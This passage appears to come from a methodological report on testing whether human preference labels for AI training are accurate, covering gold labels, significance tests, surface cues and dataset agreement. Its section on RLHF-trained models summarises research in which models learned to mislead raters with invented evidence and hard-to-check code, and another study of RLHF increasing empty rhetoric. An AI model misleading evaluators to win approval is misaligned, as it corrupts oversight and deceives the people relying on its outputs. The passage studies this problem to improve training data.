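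Their answer on cost is more convincing, because repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. They concede that human feedback may become less important as AI training changes, though they still consider it central to safety training. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common these problems are or how much they affect the finished models.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

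*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that asking raters to explain their choices can be a misleading test of whether they have real preferences. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices on a separate page. For four of the 20 pairs, that page secretly showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness", and earlier experiments found it when researchers secretly swapped photographs of faces.

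A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that a rater chose for that reason. But the 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is not an error rate for the original choices. The explanation page showed only one response, and participants had no reason to suspect a trick, so someone who would pick the same response every time could still forget which text they had picked or assume that the page was correct.

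The explanations suggest that participants often remembered something. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the explanation matched the response the person had chosen, while in 21% it matched the substitute. Most of the others were too vague to match either. AI models did the initial sorting, so these shares are approximate.

Wu also found that participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and ran separate experiments on how wrong labels affect reward models. Neither result shows whether participants would have repeated their own choices, a question Wu leaves for future work. Wu could have tested this directly by showing them the original pairs again, with both responses visible and the sides swapped. It would have been best to leave out the pairs used for the trick, because earlier experiments with faces found that a false record of someone's choice can change what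 they choose next.

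## Checking raters against known answers

Raters can repeat their own choices, agree with one another and still be wrong, as Ana and Ben were when both picked the longer answer to every tax question. To check whether raters are right, a developer needs gold labels, which are independently established answers. These are easy to get for easy comparisons, but for hard ones the developer has to know something that the raters don't.

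### Where gold labels come from

Some comparisons can be checked against an outcome recorded later. The news site Upworthy used to show readers competing headlines for the same article at random and record the clicks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used 2,892 pairs of these headlines to test whether AI models can predict which one readers click more. Clicks are a good gold label for that question but a poor one for quality, because readers may dislike click-bait and still click it.

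Luck also affects which version wins. Jung and An kept only pairs whose click rates differed significantly, and took the clearest pair from each experiment. This makes the gold labels more reliable but leaves out the near-ties, so a high score on these pairs is little evidence of accuracy on the hardest ones. Without such a filter, many recorded wins may be due to chance. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) checked 336 winners in an agency's library of A/B tests, in which a website randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page. In 148 cases (44%), the difference between the versions was not statistically significant.

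A developer can compute other answers. If two responses recommend different algorithms for finding a generator modulo n, running both will show which one works. It will not show which response is better overall, since a correct algorithm can come with an incomprehensible explanation. Some computed answers are also noisy. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) measured whether 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs improved the programs' scores, but ran each change only once. Many changes had so little effect that a different split of the data might have reversed the result.

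Another approach is to plant an error in a copy of a good response, which makes the original the right choice. *JuryProbe* (2026) did this with single facts, for example by moving the release date of the film *Pacific Rim* by two days. In the cases it presents, all three AI judges on a panel accepted the false claim, then rejected it once they had a trusted reference. Planted errors can therefore be very hard to find. But a rater who catches wrong dates may still miss weak arguments, and a clumsy alteration may be easy to spot.

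For most questions about advice or writing, the only option is to ask better-informed experts, ideally with more time and access to references. But *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the experts behind MT-Bench agreed only about 80% of the time, and that this is typical even in medicine. By the formula that converts agreement into accuracy, two equally good experts who agree 80% of the time are each right about 89% of the time. A majority of three such experts would be right about 96% of the time if their errors were independent. Both figures are probably lower on hard comparisons.

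Wherever the gold labels come from, the comparisons that have them are rarely a random sample of hard comparisons, because somebody managed to answer them. Raters may do worse on hard comparisons without gold labels.

### The binomial test

With randomised sides, the probability that a guesser gets at least k of n comparisons right is

p = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k comparisons out of n. A rater who gets 60 out of 100 right has a p-value of 2.8%. Doubling it to 5.7% gives a two-sided test, which also detects raters who are reliably wrong. That can happen on hard comparisons, for instance when the wrong answer sounds more confident.

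Without that randomisation, 50% can be too low a baseline. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked AI models yes-or-no questions about whether scientific advances would occur. The models were right 43.5% to 52.6% of the time. The highest score was better than a coin toss but worse than the 57% a model would have scored by always answering "no".

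If several raters judge the same comparisons, the developer can apply the binomial formula to the majority's choices, which gives one result per comparison. Or they can use a permutation test, in which a separate coin toss decides whether to reverse each comparison's gold label before the raters' average accuracy is recalculated. Reversing the labels doesn't change how often the raters agree with each other, so shared mistakes don't make the test look more precise than it is.

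### When the gold labels are wrong

Suppose a rater is right with probability a and the gold label is right with probability g. If their errors are independent, they match when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

m = ag + (1 − a)(1 − g)

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives m − ½ = (2g − 1)(a − ½). Errors in the gold labels therefore shrink the rater's edge over chance by a factor of 2g − 1. To estimate the true accuracy, the developer reverses this:

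a = ½ + (m − ½) / (2g − 1)

| Accuracy of the gold labels | Measured accuracy of a perfect rater | Measured accuracy of a rater who is right 60% of the time | Judgments needed to detect the 60% rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 263 |
| 90% | 90% | 58% | 411 |
| 80% | 80% | 56% | 731 |
| 70% | 70% | 54% | 1,644 |

A guesser still scores 50% on average, however poor the gold labels are. So independent errors in those labels won't make guessers look skilled, but they can easily make skilled raters score close to chance. Correcting for these errors also widens the margin of error. If measured accuracy is 58%, give or take 5 points, and the gold labels are 80% accurate, the estimate of true accuracy is 63%, give or take 8 points.

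The value of g has to be estimated on the hard comparisons themselves, because gold labels may be much less accurate there than elsewhere. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) studied ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but the figure was 61% among images that all 66 AI classifiers in one group got wrong. A developer who selects hard comparisons by looking for ones the best models fail may therefore collect mostly wrong gold labels. With two options and gold labels that are wrong 61% of the time, g is 0.39 and 2g − 1 is −0.22, so better raters would get lower scores.

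The correction also fails when the raters and the gold labels share errors. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 50 of 100 comparisons and the raters always choose it, so their accuracy is 50%. The experts who supply the gold labels are right 80 times, but all 20 of their mistakes favour the longer response. The gold labels therefore favour the longer response 70 times, and the raters' measured accuracy is 70%. The correction raises this to 83%, which is further from the true 50%.

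Dooskin suspects something similar in the agency's library. An AI judge agreed slightly more with all the recorded winners (kappa 0.14) than with the statistically significant ones (0.11). Dooskin thinks this is because the judge and the agency share folk wisdom about which designs should win. This is plausible, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

### Twenty-five researchers and 45 pairs of ideas

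In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers can predict which of two AI research ideas will work better. A pair might be two methods of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The gold labels came from published papers that had tried both ideas. The winner was the idea that did better on more benchmarks, and Wen and colleagues dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

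An AI model extracted the results, and students checked them against the papers. Over four rounds of checks, the share of labels they found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%. If 2.5% of the final labels are wrong, a researcher with a true accuracy of 60% would have a measured accuracy of 59.5%, so extraction errors would make almost no difference.

The 25 researchers specialised in language processing and had published an average of 18.6 papers each. Wen and colleagues assigned five of them to each of five topics, with 6 to 12 pairs per topic, and excluded three labels from people who had already read about both ideas. This left 222 labels on 45 pairs. The researchers spent an average of 9.1 minutes on each label. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%.

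This result is close to what guessing would produce, but the study could easily have missed a useful level of skill. The 95% interval runs from about 35% to 63%. The majority needed at least 30 right answers to beat chance in a two-sided test at the 5% level. If its true accuracy were 60%, it would have reached 30 only about one time in five.

If each researcher were right 60% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority of five would be right 68% of the time, and would get 22 or fewer right less than 1% of the time. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this kind of skill, although the researchers' choices were not independent.

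On average, a researcher's label matched the majority 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues note that this is similar to agreement between conference reviewers, but they don't give a chance baseline. Since the majority included the researcher's own vote, guessing would have produced 68.75%. With 45 pairs, the standard error of the guessing rate is about 1.8 points, so the researchers were about 3.5 standard errors above chance. Guessers would score that high in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

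The researchers therefore shared some basis for judging the ideas, but it did not measurably predict which idea would work. They may have shared a preference for mathematically complex ideas, which Wen and colleagues examined in a separate stress test. Their agreement was also weaker than 75.1% suggests, because at that figure any two researchers on a topic would have agreed on only 55% to 63% of pairs.

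Wen and colleagues also took the best researcher on each topic and found that these five were right 60% of the time. They call this a ceiling for human performance, but it isn't evidence of skill, because they used the same pairs to choose the best researchers and to score them. If five people independently guess on nine pairs, the best of them gets about 69% right on average. The average expected from guessing may be lower in this study, because people who make similar choices get similar scores, so one is less likely to score far above the others by luck. A fair test would choose the best researcher using half the pairs and score them on the other half.

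Wen and colleagues' AI system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, got 29 of the 45 right (64.4%). That is only seven more than the experts, though Wen and colleagues call it a large margin. If the system's mistakes were unrelated to the experts', we would expect the system alone to be right on about 15 pairs and the experts alone on about 8. Two equally good predictors would differ by at least that much about a fifth of the time. The evidence that the system has skill comes from the full test set, where it was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs.

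The test would have been better if each of the 222 labels had covered a different pair. The study would then have had about an 85% chance of detecting an individual accuracy of 60%, provided the experts were about equally accurate. However, with only one label per pair, it could not have measured agreement between experts.

### Experts in other fields

Neuroscientists have done better on a similar task. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) created BrainBench, which has 200 pairs of abstracts, each with a published abstract and a version with an altered result. The 171 experts picked the original 63.4% of the time, which is nearly four standard errors above chance even if we count each pair as a single judgment. Accuracy was 66.2% for answers in the top 20% of self-rated expertise on the item, so knowing the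 area well helped only a little.

BrainBench may also be an easier test. The people who altered the abstracts had to change the result significantly, and the abstract's background and methods could provide clues. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study had to choose between two ideas that somebody had thought worth trying.

Dooskin's study is the closest recent parallel to Wen and colleagues'. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience running A/B tests predicted the winner in each of 50 pairs of web pages. All 50 results were statistically significant, and each side won 25 times. The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 pairs. Their average kappa with each other was 0.53, or about 76% agreement.

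The fifteen experts agreed so often that, by Dooskin's calculation, they provided only as much information as about 1.8 independent experts. Even so, the 95% interval for their accuracy is about 38% to 59%, so this study, unlike Wen and colleagues', casts doubt on an accuracy of 60%. The paper acknowledges that Dooskin's company sells AI predictions of A/B tests and benefits if human experts look unreliable.

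Raters can also beat chance while barely agreeing with each other. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026), 48 journal editors and editorial board members read short descriptions of management research and guessed which of four tiers of journal had published it. They were right 36.2% of the time, clearly above the 25% expected from guessing, but their kappa was only 0.047. Raters with that accuracy would have a kappa of just 0.02 if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong tiers. A developer who tested only agreement might have concluded that the editors were guessing.

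In *Edustories* (Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues, 2026), five education experts assessed how teachers had handled 310 difficult situations in class. The researchers converted each assessment into a prediction of failure, short-term success or long-term success. Agreement among the experts was 0.74 (kappa), but their accuracy was only 57% to 64%. In the full dataset, always predicting long-term success would be right about 45% of the time. The gold labels are based on trainee teachers' own accounts of what happened, and the experts rated how appropriate each response was instead of predicting its result. Some of the errors may therefore come from the labels or the conversion rather than from the experts' judgment.

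| Study | Experts' accuracy | Accuracy without skill | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 48.9% (majority) | 50% | 0.10 to 0.25 (implied) |
| Dooskin | 48.5% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Gong and colleagues | 36.2% | 25% | 0.05 |
| Štefánik and colleagues | 57% to 64% | About 45% | 0.74 |

Agreement among raters is a poor guide to accuracy across these studies. The experts in Dooskin's study agreed with each other far more than the editors did, but only the editors beat chance.

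Experts' confidence is sometimes a better guide. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts to predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Overall accuracy was about 20%, on questions that often required a number or a written answer. Accuracy was about 5% on questions the experts thought nobody could answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. Luo and colleagues' neuroscientists were also more accurate when they were more confident. Dooskin's practitioners were not, and got only 49.3% of their high-confidence predictions right. Gong and colleagues found no significant link between confidence and accuracy among the editors. A developer should therefore record confidence, but check it against gold labels before using it to decide which labels to keep.

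### Where AI systems stand on the same tasks

AI models now beat the human experts on several of these tasks, though often only after training on past outcomes. On BrainBench, general-purpose language models averaged 81.4% in 2024. They chose the abstract whose text was more predictable to them, so they may have been detecting the alteration instead of predicting the science. Luo and colleagues found that the models did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so the models were at least using the rest of the abstract.

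Wen and colleagues reported that models without special training did no better than random guessing on research ideas, but GPT-4.1's score of 51.9% doesn't by itself show that it was guessing. They showed each pair to the models in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Under this rule, a model that tossed a coin each time would score 25%, while one that consistently followed an irrelevant feature would score about 50%. If GPT-4.1 was consistent on 80% of pairs, its score would mean that it was right on 65% of those.

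Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used the same strict scoring in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They trained a much smaller model that scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set. On Mule and colleagues' pairs, which compare ideas on a single benchmark, GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training and their best small model scored 77.1%.

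Newer models do well on a related task without special training. Bansal and colleagues asked models whether a change to a machine-learning program would raise or lower its score. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 82% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 78% and GPT-6 Astra 76%. These figures may understate the models' accuracy, since some of the gold labels probably reflect noise from the single run behind them. All the models scored higher when Bansal and colleagues excluded the smallest changes. The study has no human baseline, and the models could see the code, which the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study could not.

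Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 human experts for *TasteVal*, but measured something broader than choices between two ideas. Models design a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and the score depends on how much computing a model needs to match the best expert. By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Results on audience behaviour are mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the more-clicked headline in 72.1% of Jung and An's pairs. A small model picked it in 53.7% of pairs before training on past clicks and 86.5% after. On Dooskin's A/B tests with significant results, Gemini 3 Flash's picks agreed with the true winners at a kappa of 0.11, with an interval that included zero. It did better on the half of the tests where its repeated votes were most one-sided, but a stricter version of this selection rule failed to beat chance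 on new tests.

Gong and colleagues also asked models which of two research descriptions came from the higher-tier journal. Three leading models from early 2026 scored 74% to 79%, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on publication records scored 84.3%. The editors did not do this pairwise comparison, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

### Comparisons with no right answer

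No later outcome or computation can supply a gold label for the question about physically disciplining a pet, and using the majority's choice as the label doesn't solve this. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) analyses this method for doctors. If each doctor follows the consensus with probability p, a typical doctor's expected accuracy against the majority label is also p. When p is 60%, even an excellent doctor will usually score about 60%.

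On questions of value, scoring raters against the majority answer measures how conventional they are. If 60% of raters always prefer the stricter answer about pets and 40% always prefer the more permissive one, everyone in the smaller group gets an accuracy of zero, even though their choices could be just as considered and consistent as the majority's.

People's later choices aren't a gold label for values either. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well AI models anticipate which research directions a scientific community will pursue. The paper says that a close match does not imply better research, since the community may have neglected valuable ideas. Gong and colleagues likewise treat journal tier as only a proxy for research quality.

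A developer can create gold labels by writing a policy, such as a rule that the model must not recommend hitting animals, and having the people who wrote it label some pairs. Accuracy then measures how well raters apply the policy, not whether the policy is right. Some contested comparisons also involve factual questions that the developer can check separately, such as whether a training method injures dogs. If raters get those facts wrong, their disagreement may not be about values.

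For the remaining disagreement, the developer can only test whether raters repeat their choices and whether they agree with each other more than chance.

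## Ruling out shared surface cues

Raters may agree more often than chance only because of a shared cue, a surface feature that sways many of them in the same direction regardless of an answer's quality. Length is the best-known example, and others are formatting, fluency, a confident tone and apparent sophistication. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two versions of an answer about exercise, one in which exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and one in which it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". A rater who knows no physiology might mistake the jargon in the second version for expertise.

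Surface cues matter most on hard comparisons, because raters can see them at a glance even when they can't judge the substance. A developer can check for shared cues in three ways, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least effort.

### Predict the labels from cues alone

The easiest check needs no new labels. The developer lists cues a program can count, such as words, headings, bullet points and technical terms. The developer then trains a simple statistical model to predict each label from the differences in these counts between the two responses, and tests it on comparisons from prompts not used in training.

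If the model gives a probability p that a rater will pick response A, two raters who used only surface cues would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging this over all comparisons gives the agreement that the cues alone could produce.

Suppose two raters judge 600 hard comparisons and agree on 372 of them, or 62%. Raters choosing at random would agree that often far less than one time in a million. In 400 of the comparisons, one response is much longer, and each rater picks it 80% of the time. In the other 200, the lengths are about equal. If length were the only influence on their choices, which were otherwise random, the raters would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the 400 and 50% of the 200. That is 272 + 100 = 372 comparisons, the same as the observed total, so length could account for all of the agreement above chance.

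Comparing the predictor's agreement with a rater directly to the agreement between raters is a mistake. In this example, a rule that picks the longer response, or picks at random when the lengths are equal, matches 70% of each rater's labels, while the two raters match each other on 62%. The rule does better because it applies the cue more consistently than the raters do.

A developer may not think of every cue. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) finds candidates automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a model that breaks text into separate features people can name. A small number of features accounted for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, gives a multi-paragraph answer with headers as an example of a feature.

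Not every feature found this way is superficial. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a linear model to the labels in a public dataset, and the strongest feature was educational content, which is a reason to prefer a response. Clear, distinct sections, a surface cue, was also among the strongest. Someone has to sort the features by hand before the developer can call the result a cue-only predictor.

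### Repeat the permutation test on matched pairs

The predictor shows what the cues could explain. The developer can then hold the cues constant and rerun the permutation test to find out whether the raters agree about anything else.

The simplest way to rule out length as a shared cue is to keep only pairs with responses of similar length. In the example, raters agree on 100 of those 200 comparisons, so agreement falls from 62% to 50%. This is a warning sign, but raters may still have some skill that doesn't depend on length. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven points, so the true agreement rate could be as high as 57%. If raters are equally accurate on every comparison, that rate would imply that they are right about 69% of the time.

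A better method also uses the other 400 comparisons. The developer records each vote as "longer" or "shorter", groups comparisons with similar differences in length, and shuffles each rater's votes within each group. This preserves how strongly each rater favours longer responses but removes any link between the votes and other features of the responses. On the 400 comparisons, the shuffled votes agree 68% of the time on average, the same as the real votes, so the test finds no agreement beyond length. The groups have to be narrow because, if raters favour the longer response more strongly when the gap is bigger, mixing small and large gaps will leave some of length's effect in the result.

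Matching on several cues at once soon leaves too few pairs in each group. Regression can adjust for the cues together, as Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *DSArena*, a study of AI systems that analyse data. Users submit a task and their own data, then choose between two complete reports without knowing which models wrote them. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes.

The report with more words won 68.3% of the time. After adjusting for the competing models and eight other features, Sun and colleagues found no clear link between word count and winning. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of figures still multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68, enough to raise a 50% chance to 63%. Analyzing length alone would have identified the wrong cue. But regression can't show whether users liked the figures themselves or the analysis behind them.

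### Set the cue against the right answer

The most direct check is to build a set of pairs in which the cue favors the correct answer in half the pairs and the wrong answer in the rest. If the cue is length, for instance, the correct answer would be longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half.

| Rater | Accuracy when the cue favours the right answer | Accuracy when it favours the wrong answer | Average |
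|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only the cue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has some skill but leans on the cue | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Has the same skill and ignores the cue | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The average of the two columns measures a rater's skill, and the gap between them measures how much the cue influences the rater. Both columns are needed because the third rater would look worse than a guesser if judged on the conflicting pairs alone.

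Rewriting a response to build such a pair can change more than the cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues had an AI model rewrite each response to add the cue, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both.

It also helps to include pairs in which the cue barely differs. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes pairs of long answers that were similar in style but differed in factual correctness. Raters called a tie on 18% of the pairs, and when they did choose, they picked the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time on average. This suggests that people can detect some factual errors without help from style.

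Wen and colleagues ran a stress test of this kind in their study of research ideas. They selected 45 pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea was the less effective one, and found that complexity often misled the human experts but not their AI system. The experts' majority vote was right about half the time overall, so if it did worse than that on the selected pairs, it must have done better on the rest. A shared taste for mathematics would produce this pattern. But 45 pairs is a small sample, so the test is better evidence that complexity can mislead experts than of how often it does.

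Wen and colleagues checked their AI system more thoroughly, by splitting the full test set according to whether each of 289 features favoured the winning idea. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the feature favoured the winner and 68.5% when it did not, so it relied on some of these features but also had skill beyond them. The system also remained accurate when they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. A developer could test human raters the same way.

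*DSArena* has a similar test for figures. Sun and colleagues asked three AI judges to evaluate 500 of the comparisons, and found 37 in which the judges agreed that one report had better figures but the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 15 of the 37 (40.5%). In one case, a user preferred the report with stronger charts, while all three judges preferred the other report. Two of them noted that it had handled incomplete survival data properly and had not mistaken a non-significant difference for proof of no difference.

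This result is suggestive at most. Users guessing at random would choose the more correct report in 15 or fewer of the 37 comparisons about 16% of the time, and the 95% interval for the users' rate runs from about 25% to 58%. The judges decided which report was more correct, so any mistakes they share count against the users. For the same reason, the judges' scores on these pairs, 67.6% to 78.4%, are not independent evidence that they are better at spotting errors. The comparisons also include only conflicts, so they don't show whether users ignored correctness or noticed it but cared more about the charts.

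### When the cue is part of quality

People reasonably want some of these cues. Headings, for example, can make an answer clearer, and Sun and colleagues argue that good figures let users inspect the main results more easily than dense text does. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked disabled people to compare an AI model's comments on ableist language with comments from other disabled people. The participants agreed equally with both but preferred the AI's, partly for their accessible style, and that preference doesn't seem to be an error.

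Matching can remove too much, and the objection is correct on that point. If longer answers win because they cover more of the question, matching on length removes a real difference in quality along with the cue. Treating a better model's win rate as a guessing habit among labelers is the same mistake.

Comparing answers with the same content can help show whether raters respond to a surface cue itself. If they prefer a padded version of an answer to the plain one, they are responding to length; otherwise, length was probably a proxy for something else. For each of five cues (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 such pairs. The average correlation between the cues and people's choices was −0.12, so people leaned slightly against them.

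In a sample of existing training data, responses with jargon beat responses without it 54.4% of the time, but jargon was less strongly linked to winning in controlled pairs, where only the jargon differed. Structured responses won 65.5% of the time in the existing data, and structure was more strongly linked to winning in the controlled pairs. People seem to like lists for their own sake, while some of jargon's apparent appeal probably came from other features of the responses. However, most of the questions were short and general, and raters had to justify their choices. People judging answers they barely understand may rely on jargon more than these raters did.

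The developer should decide which cues count as quality before seeing the results, and list them in the instructions to raters. But if the labels reflect only an acceptable cue, such as the number of headings, there is little reason to pay experts for them, because a program can measure that cue for free.

### Rerun the tests after training

A cue that correlates with quality may stop doing so once a model learns to produce it. Suppose the more confident of two answers is better 70% of the time. Raters who judge by tone will then be right 70% of the time and pass a test against gold labels. If training on their labels makes every answer sound equally confident, the same raters will no longer be able to tell the answers apart by tone, and their accuracy will fall to 50%.

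The best-known experiment on this, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), compared small language models before and after training for human approval. In one task, the models chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice. In the other, they wrote programs.

The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks people tend to run. Then 35 experienced readers judged whether the reading answers were correct, with three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python judged whether the programs were correct, with ten minutes per program. Each task had 250 questions.

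| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. By a rough calculation, raters need to be right on about 56% of 250 questions to beat chance. With the Chatbot Arena reward, their accuracy fell from 59.2% to 51.8%, below that threshold. With the other reading reward, it fell to 41.5%, below even the 50% expected from guessing.

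The raters did not put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's arguments had more convincing invented evidence and fewer obvious contradictions, and its programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the raters' own tests. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded only correct outputs instead, correctness improved and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less.

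A later critique casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not see the passages at all. Neither it nor the model it was used to train could therefore learn much about which answers were right, so training could reward only persuasive arguments. The code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

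Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other two setups. They accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

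In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen, Zhong and colleagues replied that cutting text short is common in training software, and that they hid the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to check long documents. The second point is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about typical training, but it is more relevant to hard comparisons, where raters may be unable to check the answer and a reward model can learn only what sounds right.

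*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language also became more common.

If labels pass the test on one model's outputs, the developer must rerun it after training the model on those labels. The rerun needs fresh hard comparisons from the trained model, with new gold labels where possible. The developer should also search again for cues, because training may have strengthened one that was not on the original list. It also helps to include some of the old comparisons, judged by raters who have not seen them. If raters do as well as before on the old pairs but worse on the new ones, the drop comes from a change in the responses, not in the raters.

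## What published preference datasets show

Developers rarely publish tests like these on hard comparisons. They usually publish one agreement figure for a whole dataset, and these figures are difficult to compare across datasets because the raters, rating scales and chance baselines differ.

### Agreement in the main datasets

Early agreement rates were around 75%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 76% agreement between people and the recorded preferences for summaries, and 73% between raters for answers to general instructions. On HH-RLHF, a large public dataset from Anthropic, raters matched researchers only 63% of the time, according to Wu. One likely reason is that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair come from the same family of models and are often much alike. Shen and colleagues found many more pairs with closely matching meanings in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback,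 a dataset that GPT-4 labelled.

Two newer datasets rely on more specialised judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has 40,476 comparisons, over half of them from specialists in science, programming or particular languages. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduces TutorDuel, a set of AI tutors' answers in six teaching styles. Two of the paper's authors checked its simulated students by reading descriptions of students and choosing the answer each student would prefer.

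| Dataset | Raters | Labels per pair | Agreement | Chance baseline | Hard pairs reported separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Hired raters, compared with researchers | 1 | 63%, cited by Wu | 50% | No |
| MultiPref | Two crowdworkers and two experts | 4 | Weighted kappa of 0.268, from Zhang and colleagues | 0 | Only by the gap between models |
| HelpSteer2 | Hired raters | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa of 0.389, from Zhang and colleagues | 0 | No |
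| HelpSteer3 | Hired raters and specialists | Several | Weighted kappa of 0.890, from *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 0, unless someone selected labels for agreement | Only by subject |
| GDPval | Professionals in the relevant occupation | 3 | 70.8%, from Patwardhan and colleagues | 50% or slightly more | Only by model |
| TutorDuel | Two of the authors | 2 | 69.6%, from Puech and colleagues | 50% | No |
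| ReFigBench | People comparing rebuilt figures | Mostly 1 | 59.1% on 154 pairs, from *ReFigBench* | 50% without ties | Only for the automated judge |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Five experts | At least 2 where measured | 55.0%, from Hwang and colleagues | 50% without ties | By how close the systems are |

ScholarQA-CS2 consists of AI-written research reports, which experts took 45 to 50 minutes to judge per group of three. Its 55.0% agreement would be significantly above 50% only with about 385 or more independent pairs of judgments. Hwang and colleagues also list similar benchmarks, where agreement ranges from 68% to 84%. The benchmark at 84% compared three systems, while theirs compared six. Agreement depends on how much the systems differ as well as how good the raters are, so the higher figure doesn't mean its raters were better.

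*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human raters' scores were consistent with those of domain experts about 70% of the time, compared with 64% for a group of AI raters.

Experts also disagree with each other. In MultiPref, Jha found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of comparisons. Guessing could produce more disagreement than this, because raters could also call a tie. Two raters who called a tie a fifth of the time and otherwise picked a response at random would give different verdicts on 64%.

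### Reading a weighted kappa

The MultiPref and HelpSteer figures use a version of kappa that takes account of how far apart two ratings are:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters' scores) / (average squared gap if their scores were unrelated)

On a scale from −2 to +2, a disagreement between −2 and +2 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and +1, so the earlier formula for converting kappa into accuracy doesn't apply.

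If raters use the scale the same way, weighted kappa equals the correlation between their scores. MultiPref's 0.268 then means about 27% of the variation in one rater's scores reflects something raters share. The other 73% could be noise or stable differences of opinion. Averaging the scores of four interchangeable raters raises the shared part to 59%, by the standard formula kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation and k is the number of raters.

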